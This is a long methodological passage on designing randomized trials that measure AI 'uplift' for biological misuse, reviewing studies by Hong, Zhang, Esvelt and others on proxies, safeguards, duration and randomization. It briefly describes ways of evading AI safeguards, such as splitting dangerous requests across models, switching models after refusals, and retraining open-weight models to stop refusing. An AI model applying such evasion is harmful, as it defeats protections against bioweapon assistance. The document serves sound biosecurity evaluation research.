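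The assumption of equal intent is also doubtful. Biological attacks remain extremely rare despite thousands of new PhDs each year, and Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use them. Yet some of the best-known attackers were highly trained. The FBI concluded that an American biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included trained scientists, made the sarin nerve gas for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway but dispersed it badly. A skilled group may therefore need the most help outside its own specialty, so a trial of trained people should include tasks outside theirs.

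The case for studying trained people first depends largely on their ability to spot errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models frequently gave the Active Site novices incorrect advice, some of which a trained person might have caught. They also found that newer models give better advice. As errors become rarer, trained people's advantage shrinks, and on written tasks it may already be small. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models outscored experts with only the internet on three of four benchmarks. The study did not test experts with models, who might have scored higher still.

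The line between the two groups may also be in the wrong place. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If this is right, the people of concern include many who have taken a few laboratory courses, a far larger group than those with doctorates.

### Esvelt's trial with graduate-trained biologists

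There is little direct evidence on trained people. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) gave 12 people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict the consequences of releasing mirror-image bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are reversed copies of those in natural life. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He randomly assigned ten participants to use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two to use web search alone. He drew his scoring rubric from a 299-page technical report on the subject that he had co-written. The report was about to be published, and none of the participants knew of it.

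The group with the model averaged 28.5 points out of 100 and the two people without it averaged 43.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. Most participants with the model seem to have accepted its early, mistaken assertions. Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to reveal anything, and its summary scored 80. When he did the same with a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, it scored 5.

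Based on this, he proposes four stages. At stage 1, a model cannot reason about the threat even when an expert who knows of it asks the questions. At stage 2 it can when that expert asks, at stage 3 it also can when an expert who does not know of the threat asks, and at stage 4 it can when anyone asks.

The trial cannot show whether the model helped or hindered, because two people are far too few for a control arm. The gap between 28.5 and 80 doesn't measure the value of training either, since all the participants had graduate training. Esvelt had the answer as well, and he acknowledges that his prompts may have leaked some of it. Copies of Sonnet 3.5 also did the grading. He calls the work a case study, and the model dates from October 2024. If his stages are right, trials with trained people would usually give earlier warning than trials with novices, but he notes that a model could jump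 from stage 2 to stage 4 in a single generation.

No published laboratory trial seems to have tested trained people, and METR urges researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. The most useful next trial would recruit people with routine laboratory skills alongside novices and give both groups the same tasks to test which group gains first.

### Pay as a substitute for determination

A real attacker may work for months without pay and at the risk of prison. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Because hourly pay mainly rewards attendance, a team that wants to imitate an attacker's determination can also pay participants for each milestone they reach, on the same terms in both arms.

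Paskov and colleagues point out that such bonuses give people in the control arm a reason to cheat. Most participants on the written tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* were staff on hourly pay with no reward for performance. They had little to gain from secretly using a chatbot, but also less reason to persist with a hard question.

More motivation does not necessarily increase uplift. A determined person in the control arm will search for longer and may find what the model would have told her, which narrows the gap between the two arms. A team could test this by randomly assigning each participant's bonus size as well as their arm. Unlike participants, attackers also have to hide, so they may avoid a model whose provider monitors its users.

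### Volunteers, dropouts and uneven arms

Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed recruited whoever was convenient, through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. People who can give up 39 half-days in summer probably have more free time and more interest in science than the average person. A recruitment notice that mentions AI may attract enthusiasts, who could get more out of the model and be more disappointed if assigned to the control arm. Neutral wording helps, and so does publishing how many people applied, qualified and enrolled.

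Dropout was almost equal in the two arms of the Active Site trial, but the people who left one arm may still have differed from those who left the other. Researchers can partly correct for this by reweighting. If half of the participants without a science background leave and everyone else stays, each remaining non-scientist counts twice. Reweighting can only correct for traits that the team recorded, so it would miss unmeasured differences in frustration, for example.

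Chance can also put most of the experienced people in one arm. If 12 of 40 participants have laboratory experience, there is about an 8 percent chance that nine or more of them land in the same arm. A team can prevent this by stratifying, which means sorting participants into bands by experience and assigning half of each band to each arm. Hong and colleagues stratified only by morning or afternoon session, to manage laboratory space, and their arms were still well balanced. A team should measure experience before assignment. Hong and colleagues gave their baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants had begun working with or without the models.

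Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the models' effect on cell culture. But they had excluded experienced people, so the trial could not show how the models would affect someone with a biology degree and a year of lab work. A study needs to recruit people with that background to support claims about them.

| Claim | Sample it needs |
|---|---|
| The model helps beginners with this task | People below a stated limit of experience, from more than one field of study |
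| The model brings beginners up to specialist level | Beginners with the model and specialists without it, on the same task with the same time limit |
| The model helps trained people past a gap in their knowledge | People with laboratory skills who have never done the step under study, in both arms |
| The model helps specialists do something new | Specialists from several subfields, preferably in a crossover design |
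| Training changes how much the model helps | Beginners and trained people in one trial, with enough of each to compare the two uplifts |
| Determined people gain more from the model | Participants randomly assigned to different bonuses as well as to arms |
| The model helps small groups | Many whole teams, because each team counts as one observation |
| The model helps a state weapons programme | Specialists with comparable equipment and support, whom few teams outside government could assemble |

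## Specifying the model, its safeguards and the training participants get

In an uplift study, "access to AI" includes the model version, whether it has safeguards and tools, any limit on use, the interface, and the participant's skill in using the model. Changing any of these changes the treatment, and therefore the estimand, so two teams can recruit the same kind of people and set the same task but still run different experiments.

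| Part of the treatment | One choice, and what the result describes | Another choice, and what the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A fixed version: that version, even after its provider replaces it | Whatever the provider offers each day: a product over a stated period |
| Safeguards | On: the help people get from the product as released | Off: the help they would get if the safeguards failed |
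| Tools | None: what the model can recall and reason out | Web search and code: what it can also look up and calculate |
| Agents, which carry out many steps on their own | Excluded: a person working with an adviser | Included: a person delegating work they may not understand |
| Usage limits | Those of a free account: a casual user | A large budget: an attacker who will pay for help |
| Interface | The same layout in both arms: the effect of the model | A commercial app: the effect of the whole product |
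| User's skill | Untrained: people as they are now | Trained: people after practice |

The interface is easy to overlook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises teams to give the control arm the same layout with the AI features disabled, so that they don't attribute the effects of better page design to the model. But an attacker would probably use the commercial app with all its conveniences. A team that wants to know the risk from a released product should therefore test the app, even though it won't be able to tell which part of the app helped.

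### Safeguards on or off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters over questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who seem to be planning harm. A trial with all these safeguards in place estimates the risk from the model as deployed, while a trial with none of them estimates what the model could contribute if they failed, for example because someone published a way around them or stole the model's weights.

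Suppose 3 percent of beginners succeed with the internet alone, 12 percent with a model without safeguards, and 5 percent with the same model with safeguards. Uplift is 9 percentage points in the trial without safeguards and 2 points in the trial with them. If a share q of attackers get past the safeguards, the overall success rate is 12q + 5(1 − q) percent, which is 7.1 percent when q is 0.3.

Uplift trials are a poor way to estimate how likely people are to get past a model's safeguards. Beginners recruited for a biology task may give up at the first refusal, whereas outside the trial one skilled person can find a way round and share it with everyone else. Specialists can estimate this better in a red-team exercise, and repeat it whenever the developer changes a filter. A human trial is slower and costs more, so a team that can afford only one should normally run it without safeguards,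 because a new filter will not make that result out of date. For an open-weight model this is the only sensible choice, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing. Removing a closed model's safeguards requires the developer's cooperation, so outside teams often have to leave them on.

Leaving safeguards on does not guarantee that the trial tests them. Misuse studies use harmless substitute tasks, and a filter built to catch dangerous requests may never react to them. If it doesn't, the trial measures something close to the model's capability without safeguards. A filter can also block innocent biology questions, which makes uplift look smaller than it may be after the next update. Researchers should therefore report how often the model refused and whether the provider exempted their accounts from its usual monitoring.

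### Fixed versions, changing products and several models

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want providers to guarantee a fixed model for the length of a study and to label both the model and its configuration with version identifiers. The configuration needs its own label because a provider can change the instructions, filters or tools without changing the model. Many providers let programmers request a dated version, or snapshot, but update the consumer app without notice. The snapshot usually lacks some of the app's features, so a team has to decide whether stability or realism matters more for its research question.

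If an unannounced update halfway through a trial raises the treatment arm's success rate from 10 to 20 percent, the measured rate will be about 15 percent, which is not the rate for either version of the model. A team that cannot freeze the model can at least detect the change by sending the model the same test questions every day. If participants enter both arms throughout the study, the team can also compare uplift before and after the change, though with fewer participants in each comparison. The risk of an update partway through is small for short laboratory sessions and large for studies that last for months.

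Teams must also decide how many models to offer participants. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a treatment arm with that model alone. A government that wants to know how much help is publicly available may prefer to offer several, because an attacker can check one model's answer against another's, or split a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts and give each to a different model. The study then measures the combined effect of all the models, which nobody can attribute to one developer.

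### Eight task sets and several models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested novices with and without access to AI models. ("Dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm, and "in silico" means on a computer.) In the treatment condition, participants could choose from several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. In the control condition, participants searched the web in a mode that leaves out Google's AI summaries.

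One cohort of ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months and alternated between the two conditions from task to task. The other cohort of 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer coding tasks. Most of them did one task, in a randomly assigned condition.

| Task set | Content | Time limit | Scores |
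|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 questions on troubleshooting experiments | 1.5 hours each | Novices 5.1% without models, 27.7% with them; experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 questions on practical work with pathogens | 1.5 hours each | Novices 10.4% without models, 41.3% with them; experts 31.0%; models alone 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 questions on laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours each | Novices with models 25.3%; experts 32.5%; models alone 49.2% |
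| LAB-Bench | 28 questions on practical research | 1.5 hours each | Novices with models 42.2%; models alone 60.5% |
| World Class Biology | 20 research questions | 6 hours each | Novices did better with models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 very hard questions | 4 hours each | Novices with models 27.8%; models alone 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |
| ABC-Bench | 3 coding tasks | 5 hours each | On one task, 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them; on another, zero in both conditions |
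| Long-Form Virology | 1 design problem in six parts | 13 hours | 58.2% without models, 53.4% with them |

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is a factor of only about 3.4. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the paper describes its confidence interval that way. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18 percent, close to the reported figure. The plainest summary is a gain of roughly 12 percentage points.

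Long-Form Virology was the only exception, with no significant difference between the two conditions. Participants in both conditions received the scientific paper the problem was based on, so they did not need to do much of the searching that a model might have done for them.

### How far the results reach

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with the help of chatbots, objects that 17 percent is still low competence. But the questions were hard for everyone, and novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, which weakens the objection. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for a question and no AI, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the same questions, so experts might have scored higher with more time.

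The small sample is a more serious weakness. The results for six of the eight sets come from ten people, and on most of those sets only two people attempted each question. The researchers could average out differences in difficulty across 206 questions, but ten people are too few to estimate reliably how much novices vary.

The 89.6 percent figure on safeguards needs the most care. It is the share of cases in which a language model read participants' notes on a task and found no complaints about refusals or filters. The abstract describes it as the share of participants who reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use information. The standard questions that prompted the notes asked when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, not about safeguards. The percentages published alongside this one all fit a total of 77, but the study had 57 participants, so the count probably includes some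 people more than once. Scale AI's own summary of the study goes further than the evidence, describing nearly 90 percent as "indicating no meaningful barriers".

*Novice Uplift?* argues that most of the tasks were too benign to trigger any safeguard, and that Long-Form Virology was the only real exception. That probably goes too far, since two of the other sets concern work with viruses and human pathogens. Still, an absence of refusals is weak evidence about safeguards unless the researchers show that the same requests should have triggered them. The post also criticises Zhang and colleagues for not examining whether participants switched models after a refusal. The study platform logged the queries, so somebody could still check.

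Scale AI does not answer these criticisms directly in its summary, but it does acknowledge that anyone would still have to put such knowledge into practice. Zhang and colleagues list several limitations, including participants' expectations about AI and the addition of a new model, Claude Opus 4, midway through the study. Only 11 percent of participants used the new model. The researchers found no significant effect on the results, but with so few users they could have detected only a large one.

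### Why the models often did better alone

On the molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49.2 percent and novices using models scored 25.3 percent. A person who pasted in each question and copied out the answer might have scored nearly twice as high as the novices. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but this is a correlation, and people may have deferred more on questions that were easy for the models.

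Novices find it hard to know when to defer to a model. About half of the participants' records contained doubts about which model to believe, and 83 percent mentioned checking an answer. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When participants with models said they were 100 percent sure, they averaged about 45 percent accuracy, compared with about 35 percent for equally certain participants without models.

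On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models beat even the best model working alone, but this is weak evidence that people add something. The result rests on 18 questions with one person on each, and the researchers stopped collecting data early because some participants found questions from the set posted in full online.

Safeguards can also distort comparisons between people and models. On Long-Form Virology, two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. Their average therefore understates what those models could do, so a team making this comparison should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

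### Training and selecting users

A team can narrow the gap between the scores of assisted users and the model alone by choosing participants who already use AI well. However, these participants may also be better at searching the web, which would raise the control arm's score. Questionnaires about AI use are a weak basis for selection. A better test is to give applicants an unrelated problem that the model can solve alone and measure how much of its score they reach with its help.

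Giving all participants the same training course sets a minimum level of skill. Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training but still suspected that using the model effectively might take more skill than that. All participants should take the course before random assignment. If only the treatment arm takes it, the measured uplift will include the effect of any general advice about planning or checking sources. A useful course would teach people to give the model the whole problem, ask what information is missing and test its answer. If the course also teaches them to get round refusals, the trial can't measure how well safeguards stop untrained users, and researchers must report that limitation.

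Participants may still differ in AI skill after training. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring that skill before assignment and stratifying by it. It estimates that testing whether skilled users gain more takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether studies that follow its guidelines turn out better.

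Another option is to pair each participant in the model arm with a skilled prompter. This brings the result closer to the most help the model can give, which is useful for a safety threshold. The prompter should know no more about the task than the participant does, or the trial will also measure the prompter's expertise. To keep the comparison fair, each participant in the control arm needs a helper who is equally skilled at searching the web.

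### What a person adds to an agent

For a task done entirely on a computer, the person's contribution is the assisted score minus the score of the model working alone. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, it was about −24 points on the molecular biology questions and close to zero on the pathogen questions. An attacker who noticed that their input was lowering the score would interfere less with the model's work. On such tasks, the model's score alone may be a better guide to what a practised attacker could achieve than the score of novices who are new to the system.

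The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and participants mostly used them as advisers. A current agent can work for hours with little supervision. It can search for information, write and run code, find its mistakes and try again. The person still has to choose the goal, pay for the system, respond when it refuses and supply facts it cannot observe, such as what equipment is in the room. Above all, they have to do the physical work or find someone else to do it.

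A treatment arm in 2026 should therefore include a fixed version of an agent, with a stated budget and the tools an attacker could obtain. Training should encourage participants to let the agent attempt the whole task before they step in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests counting people as compliant if, for example, they used the assigned tool on more than 80 percent of tasks. Usage measures like this will not work well for agents, because the number of instructions a participant gives may not reflect how much of the work the agent does. The team should log which steps the participant did and which the agent did.

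A study that gives novices an AI agent should also run the agent alone on the same tasks, many times and with the same budget. If the agent does as well alone as with a novice, researchers can use automated runs for the computer-based steps and save human participants for steps that need a person.

In a case between these two, a novice uses AI to design an experiment, and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes this case as relatively unexplored. The novice's lack of bench skill would then hardly matter. In a trial of this arrangement, both arms would send their designs to the same laboratory, and the protocol would have to state whether the laboratory's staff may correct mistakes. If they may, they can fix poor designs from either arm, which will make the model's contribution look smaller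 than it was.

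## Choosing tasks, duration and success criteria

No experiment can directly measure whether a model helps people carry out a biological attack, because the participants would have to attempt one. Researchers instead measure a proxy endpoint, such as a test score, a written plan or a harmless virus produced in a laboratory. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners about such tasks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. They report that it is hard to construct a good proxy and to judge how good it is.

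How closely a proxy task must match a real attack depends on the claim being made. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns cyber attacks, counts a proxy task as adequate if a model's failure at it implies that the danger in question is of no concern. The task must therefore be one that an attacker could not avoid, and it must be no harder than the matching part of an attack. To show that a model is dangerous, researchers need a task at which success makes a successful attack likely. For someone who means to grow a virus in cells, keeping the cells alive meets the requirement for ruling out danger, but it falls well short of the requirement for showing danger because so many steps follow.

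### What medicine learned about substitute outcomes

Medical researchers often measure a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, because the outcome they care about takes years to appear. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20 and 78 percent of trials use one as their primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful surrogate. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but according to *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993), trials had by then amply shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a trial of a new drug only had to show that the drug lowered blood pressure.

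Other surrogates that looked just as plausible also failed. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* recounts how drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased arrhythmia-related deaths. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone improved blood sugar, but later evidence, including a six-year trial with 4,447 patients, linked it to more hospital admissions for heart failure and found no cardiovascular benefit. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes this case and reports that trials with a surrogate as the primary outcome overestimate benefits by more than 40 percent.

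*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of evidence that the ICH, which issues guidelines on drug trials, looks for in a surrogate endpoint. The surrogate should have a plausible biological link to the outcome, patients with better surrogate values should have better outcomes, and treatments that change the surrogate should change the outcome to match. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate surrogates usually meet the standard for individual patients but more rarely meet it for treatments.

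Uplift studies can fail in the same way. Suppose that, among people without AI, those who score 80 on a biology test succeed in the laboratory 60 percent of the time and those who score 40 succeed 10 percent of the time. The test predicts laboratory success because both depend on training. If a model raises a novice's score from 40 to 80 by supplying the answers, the novice still lacks the training, and their chance of success in the laboratory may still be close to 10 percent. The test could also miss real uplift, since a model might add nothing to the score and still help someone recover from a failed experiment, which the test doesn't measure.

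Nobody can check whether uplift on a proxy matches uplift in real attacks, but researchers can check one proxy against a more realistic one. They could randomly assign people to arms, give everyone a written test and then a hands-on task, and compare the two uplifts. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a further check, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Analysts predict hands-on success from the arm and the test score together. If including the arm doesn't improve on a prediction from the score alone, the score may account for the arm's whole effect. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people with equal scores in the two arms may differ in other ways.

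In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose doing such checks systematically. Researchers would describe tasks along common dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and require a proxy to predict performance on similar harmless tasks before anyone applies it to a dangerous one. Their suggested minimum is an out-of-sample R² of 0.25, meaning the proxy explains a quarter of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. That is a low threshold, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. A proxy could also meet it by predicting who performs well without predicting how much a model helps.

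Evidence suggests the choice of proxy matters a great deal. Novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* scored far higher on virology questions when they had access to models. Hong and colleagues used models of the same generation, chosen partly for their results on the same virology test. Access to those models did not significantly raise task completion in the laboratory. The two studies had different participants and time limits, so this is only a rough comparison.

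### Four kinds of task

| Task | Realism | Cost | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Lowest, since nothing has to work | Low; a computer can mark them | Low if the questions leave out sensitive detail |
| Written plans | Low to moderate; a plan can persuade a judge and still fail | Moderate; specialists must grade them | Can be high, because a good attack plan is itself dangerous |
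| Computer-based design | High for steps that an attacker would do on a computer | Moderate | Depends on whether the product would work outside the study |
| Hands-on work | Highest, since the product has to pass a physical test | Highest; a laboratory, staff and weeks of pay | Accidents and transferable skills; modest with harmless materials |

A less realistic study may produce a more dangerous document, because a written plan usually concerns the real weapon, while laboratory work can use a harmless substitute task. In cybersecurity, teams can build an isolated copy of a network to attack, so computer-based tasks come close to reproducing an entire real attack.

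Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed considered paper plans a highly dubious proxy for a realistic threat. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) similarly criticizes the early RAND and OpenAI studies for drawing conclusions about attacks or the creation of threats from tests of planning and access to information. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reserves the term "real uplift risk" for help with execution, because the gap between describing a design and carrying it out is large, especially for people without relevant expertise.

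A sensible rule is to use the cheapest task that includes the difficulty that stops people. A written task may be enough if beginners fail because they cannot find the right method, but not if they fail because their cells die.

### From a threat scenario to a task

A team can derive its tasks from a scenario in five steps.

1. List everything the imagined attacker must do, from the first decision to the harm.
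2. Note the knowledge, manual skill, equipment and time that each step requires.
3. Ask specialists, and preferably test, where people without AI get stuck.
4. Choose steps where a model might plausibly help and where failure would stop the attacker.
5. Find a harmless task that needs the same skills, and publish the list of steps left out.

McCaslin and colleagues describe a trade-off in the fourth step. A study can follow the whole chain with few instructions, or examine one link closely, for instance by giving everyone a clear protocol and measuring hands-on skill. If participants already have the protocol, the model can't help by finding one. Combining results from separate links to estimate the whole chain requires further assumptions.

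Four parts of the chain usually go missing.

- Acquiring material. Hong and colleagues stocked the laboratory, though participants still had to pick the right items from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. A team could also give participants a budget and have them order harmless supplies from real catalogues.
- Setting up a workspace. Participants normally walk into an equipped room. They could instead draw up the equipment list for a harmless experiment, and specialists could check it.
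- Joining the steps. In the Active Site trial, participants who failed to assemble their own DNA still received what they needed for virus production. Making each person use their own product would show how errors build up, but far fewer people would reach the end.
- Avoiding detection. A participant with permission to be in the laboratory has nothing to hide, and a study that taught people to hide would create a hazard of its own. Specialists can at least judge how conspicuous a plan is.

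Because of these omissions, success rates overestimate what an attacker would achieve. The omissions can bias estimates of uplift in either direction, since a model may be better or worse at logistics than at biology. Most studies also leave out the release of the finished weapon. According to Transformer, most evaluations concern design and production, yet Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack fell short at release. A study that ended with production would have recorded that attack as a success. The cult had planned to spread the sarin as an aerosol, which could have killed hundreds of people, but instead punctured plastic bags of it with umbrella tips.

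An attacker can also choose among routes to the same end. Suppose there are four, each with a 2 percent chance of success, and a model raises the chance to 12 percent on one of them and does nothing for the other three. A study of any of those three will correctly find no uplift, but an attacker who asks the model which route suits him may well take the fourth. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers must narrow the routes to study anything, but that finding no uplift on one does not rule out uplift on the others. A null result on one route is informative about another only to the extent that the two share steps. Even within a route, a study whose laboratory is equipped for a single method cannot measure the benefit of a model that recommends an easier one.

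### Completion, progress, speed and quality

Completion is the easiest outcome to defend, because an unfinished weapon is unlikely to kill anyone. But when few people finish, measuring only completion discards most of the data. In an invented trial, 40 people in each arm spend six weeks on a harmless task with six steps. The table shows how many reached each step.

| Step reached | Control arm | Treatment arm |
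|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 38 |
| 2 | 22 | 33 |
| 3 | 15 | 26 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 (task complete) | 4 | 4 |
| Average number of steps | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Completion is 10 percent in both arms (95 percent confidence interval for the difference roughly −13 to +13 points). If the team had named step 4 as a milestone, it would report that 45 percent of one arm and 25 percent of the other reached it (p-value about 0.10). The average number of steps completed differs by one between the arms (95 percent confidence interval about 0.2 to 1.8, p-value about 0.01). The step count is more sensitive because it uses the progress of all 80 people, whereas the completion rate depends on the eight who finished.

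The result has two possible explanations. The model may bring people to the hard part sooner, in which case more of them would finish given more time. Or it may help only with the easy steps, while the last steps stop participants in both arms equally. The model may also have helped weaker participants reach step 4, so the participants who got that far in each arm are no longer comparable. Their completion rates, 4 of 10 in the control arm and 4 of 18 in the treatment arm, therefore don't show that the model hinders people on the later steps.

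Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the treatment arm ahead at 21 of 22 steps across four tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 22 comparisons are far from independent. Everyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. Using a statistical model of each participant's furthest step, they estimated the probability that AI access helped at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. A step should also count only if someone has checked the work. For example, participants with AI models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the correct materials about as often as the control arm.

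Measuring time to success can reveal help that completion rates miss. In the cell culture task, the treatment arm succeeded about six days earlier on average. An average like this must include the people who never finished, because comparing only the finishers recreates the problem with step 4. Studies usually include them by following everyone up to the same final day.

Grading for quality suits written work, but the result can depend on the scoring rule. In OpenAI's study, as Walsh describes it, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones and could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. That rule makes sense if an attacker could not get past the missed step, but not if he could find it in another source. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* supplemented all-or-nothing marks with a count of the changes needed to correct each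 answer, and participants who used a model did better on that measure too.

A study meant to inform a safety decision should normally use completion or a late milestone as its primary endpoint, with step counts defined in advance as a secondary one. If a pilot suggests that hardly anyone will finish, the study should make step counts primary and completion or the late milestone secondary.

### How long participants should work

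The longest laboratory trial offered each participant 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. Long-Form Virology allowed 13 hours, and Esvelt's participants had one hour. Real programmes can run for months or years, and a group such as Aum Shinrikyo can also divide the work. Ten people working eight hours a day would put in 156 hours in two days and about 20,000 in a year.

A short study can overstate uplift if the model saves time but persistent participants would eventually succeed without it. The two arms could then differ at eight weeks and converge by six months. A short study can also understate uplift if people need weeks to learn to use the model or to reach the step where it helps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, scores with models rose over time on most task sets while scores without them stayed largely flat, so stopping early would have made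 uplift look smaller. Teams should publish weekly success rates so readers can see whether the gap was still growing when the study ended.

The number of attempts matters as much as the number of hours. Suppose attempts are independent, and each succeeds 10 percent of the time without a model and 20 percent with one.

| Attempts allowed | Control arm | Treatment arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
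| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 26 points | 1.6 |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 11 points | 1.1 |

With 20 attempts, nearly everyone succeeds, so the model has little room to improve results (a ceiling effect). A floor effect, where hardly anyone in either arm succeeds, also hides any uplift. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure, and a model that explains what went wrong may help most on the second or third try. A study that allows only one attempt would miss this help.

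Fatigue can raise or lower the uplift estimate. Tired participants in the control arm may stop searching while those with a model get another answer in seconds, which raises the estimate. Tired participants with a model may also stop checking its answers, which lowers the estimate. Shorter sessions reduce both effects, and questionnaires about effort and frustration, which Hong and colleagues used, can show whether one arm is tiring faster.

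### Pilot testing

A pilot has to establish how hard the task is, but a small pilot can give only a rough estimate. If none of ten people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If none of 30 succeed, the upper limit falls to about 10 percent. Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to plan their trial, and assumed that 18.8 percent of the control arm and 40.4 percent of the treatment arm would finish the core tasks. Only about 6 percent of all participants did.

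The researchers also had to adjust standards during and after the trial. On the second day they added an easier pipetting standard because too few people were qualifying for the later tasks. After the trial they cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure, in line with what their own staff could produce. They did this before anyone knew which results belonged to which arm, so they could not have chosen the change to favour one. A pilot in which staff attempted the task under participants' conditions might have shown earlier that the standards were too strict.

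Pilots can also use AI agents as stand-in participants, as one practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues. Agents are a cheap way to find loopholes in a task, but they may behave quite differently from people, so researchers cannot use them to judge how difficult the task will be for a novice.

| Sign in the pilot | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the control arm succeed at the first attempt | Too easy | Raise the standard or start from an earlier step |
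| Novices do as well as specialists | Too easy, or the task needs no special skill | Choose another step of the scenario |
| Most people in both arms stall at the same step | Too hard | Allow more time, or supply that step's product and test what follows |
| Many people never begin | Too hard, or the instructions are unclear | Interview them, then rewrite the instructions |
| Staff cannot meet the standard | Too hard | Reset the standard before the trial |
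| The answer appears in full on the web | Wrong route | Write new questions |
| Participants can pick the right item from three by guessing | Wrong route | Offer more options or ask for reasons |
| The handout contains what the model would have supplied | Wrong route | Withhold it from both arms |
| People submit correct results without the intermediate products | Wrong route | Collect and check each product |
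| An agent earns full marks without doing the work | Wrong route | Grade the product itself instead of a report about it |

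## Random assignment, separation of the arms and blind grading

Once a pilot shows that the task is neither too easy nor too hard, the team can randomly assign participants to arms. Staff can undermine the comparison if they can foresee the assignments. The comparison can also become unreliable later if people in the control arm gain access to a chatbot or graders can tell which arm an answer came from.

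### From a random list to an assignment

Researchers can easily generate a random list, but it is harder to prove that they used the first one, since someone could generate 50 and keep the one that puts the ablest people in the treatment arm. Hong and colleagues guarded against this in the Active Site trial by giving the job to an independent statistician, whose program took its starting values from the Randomness Beacon, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology service that continuously publishes new random numbers. The team registered in advance the times at which it would take the numbers. Nobody could know the numbers before then, and an auditor with the list of participants can rerun the program and check the result. This check works only if the team also fixes the order of the names beforehand, because reordering them would change who lands in which arm.

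The next step is to conceal the list from everyone who enrols participants. If a coordinator knows that the next place is in the treatment arm and the next applicant seems unpromising, she can ask him to come back tomorrow and give the place to someone more promising. In the Active Site trial, the statistician uploaded the list directly to REDCap, a database for research data, which hid the assignments from staff. The team also assigned all 153 people in a single batch after they had enrolled and trained, so the assignments could not influence who enrolled.

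Alternating between conditions in a fixed order is easier to organise than random assignment, but it doesn't conceal which condition comes next. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the ten people who answered written questions alternated between working with and without models. Someone who had just finished a task with the models knew the next would be without them, and could have saved their effort for the tasks with models. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but a random order would have removed the doubt.

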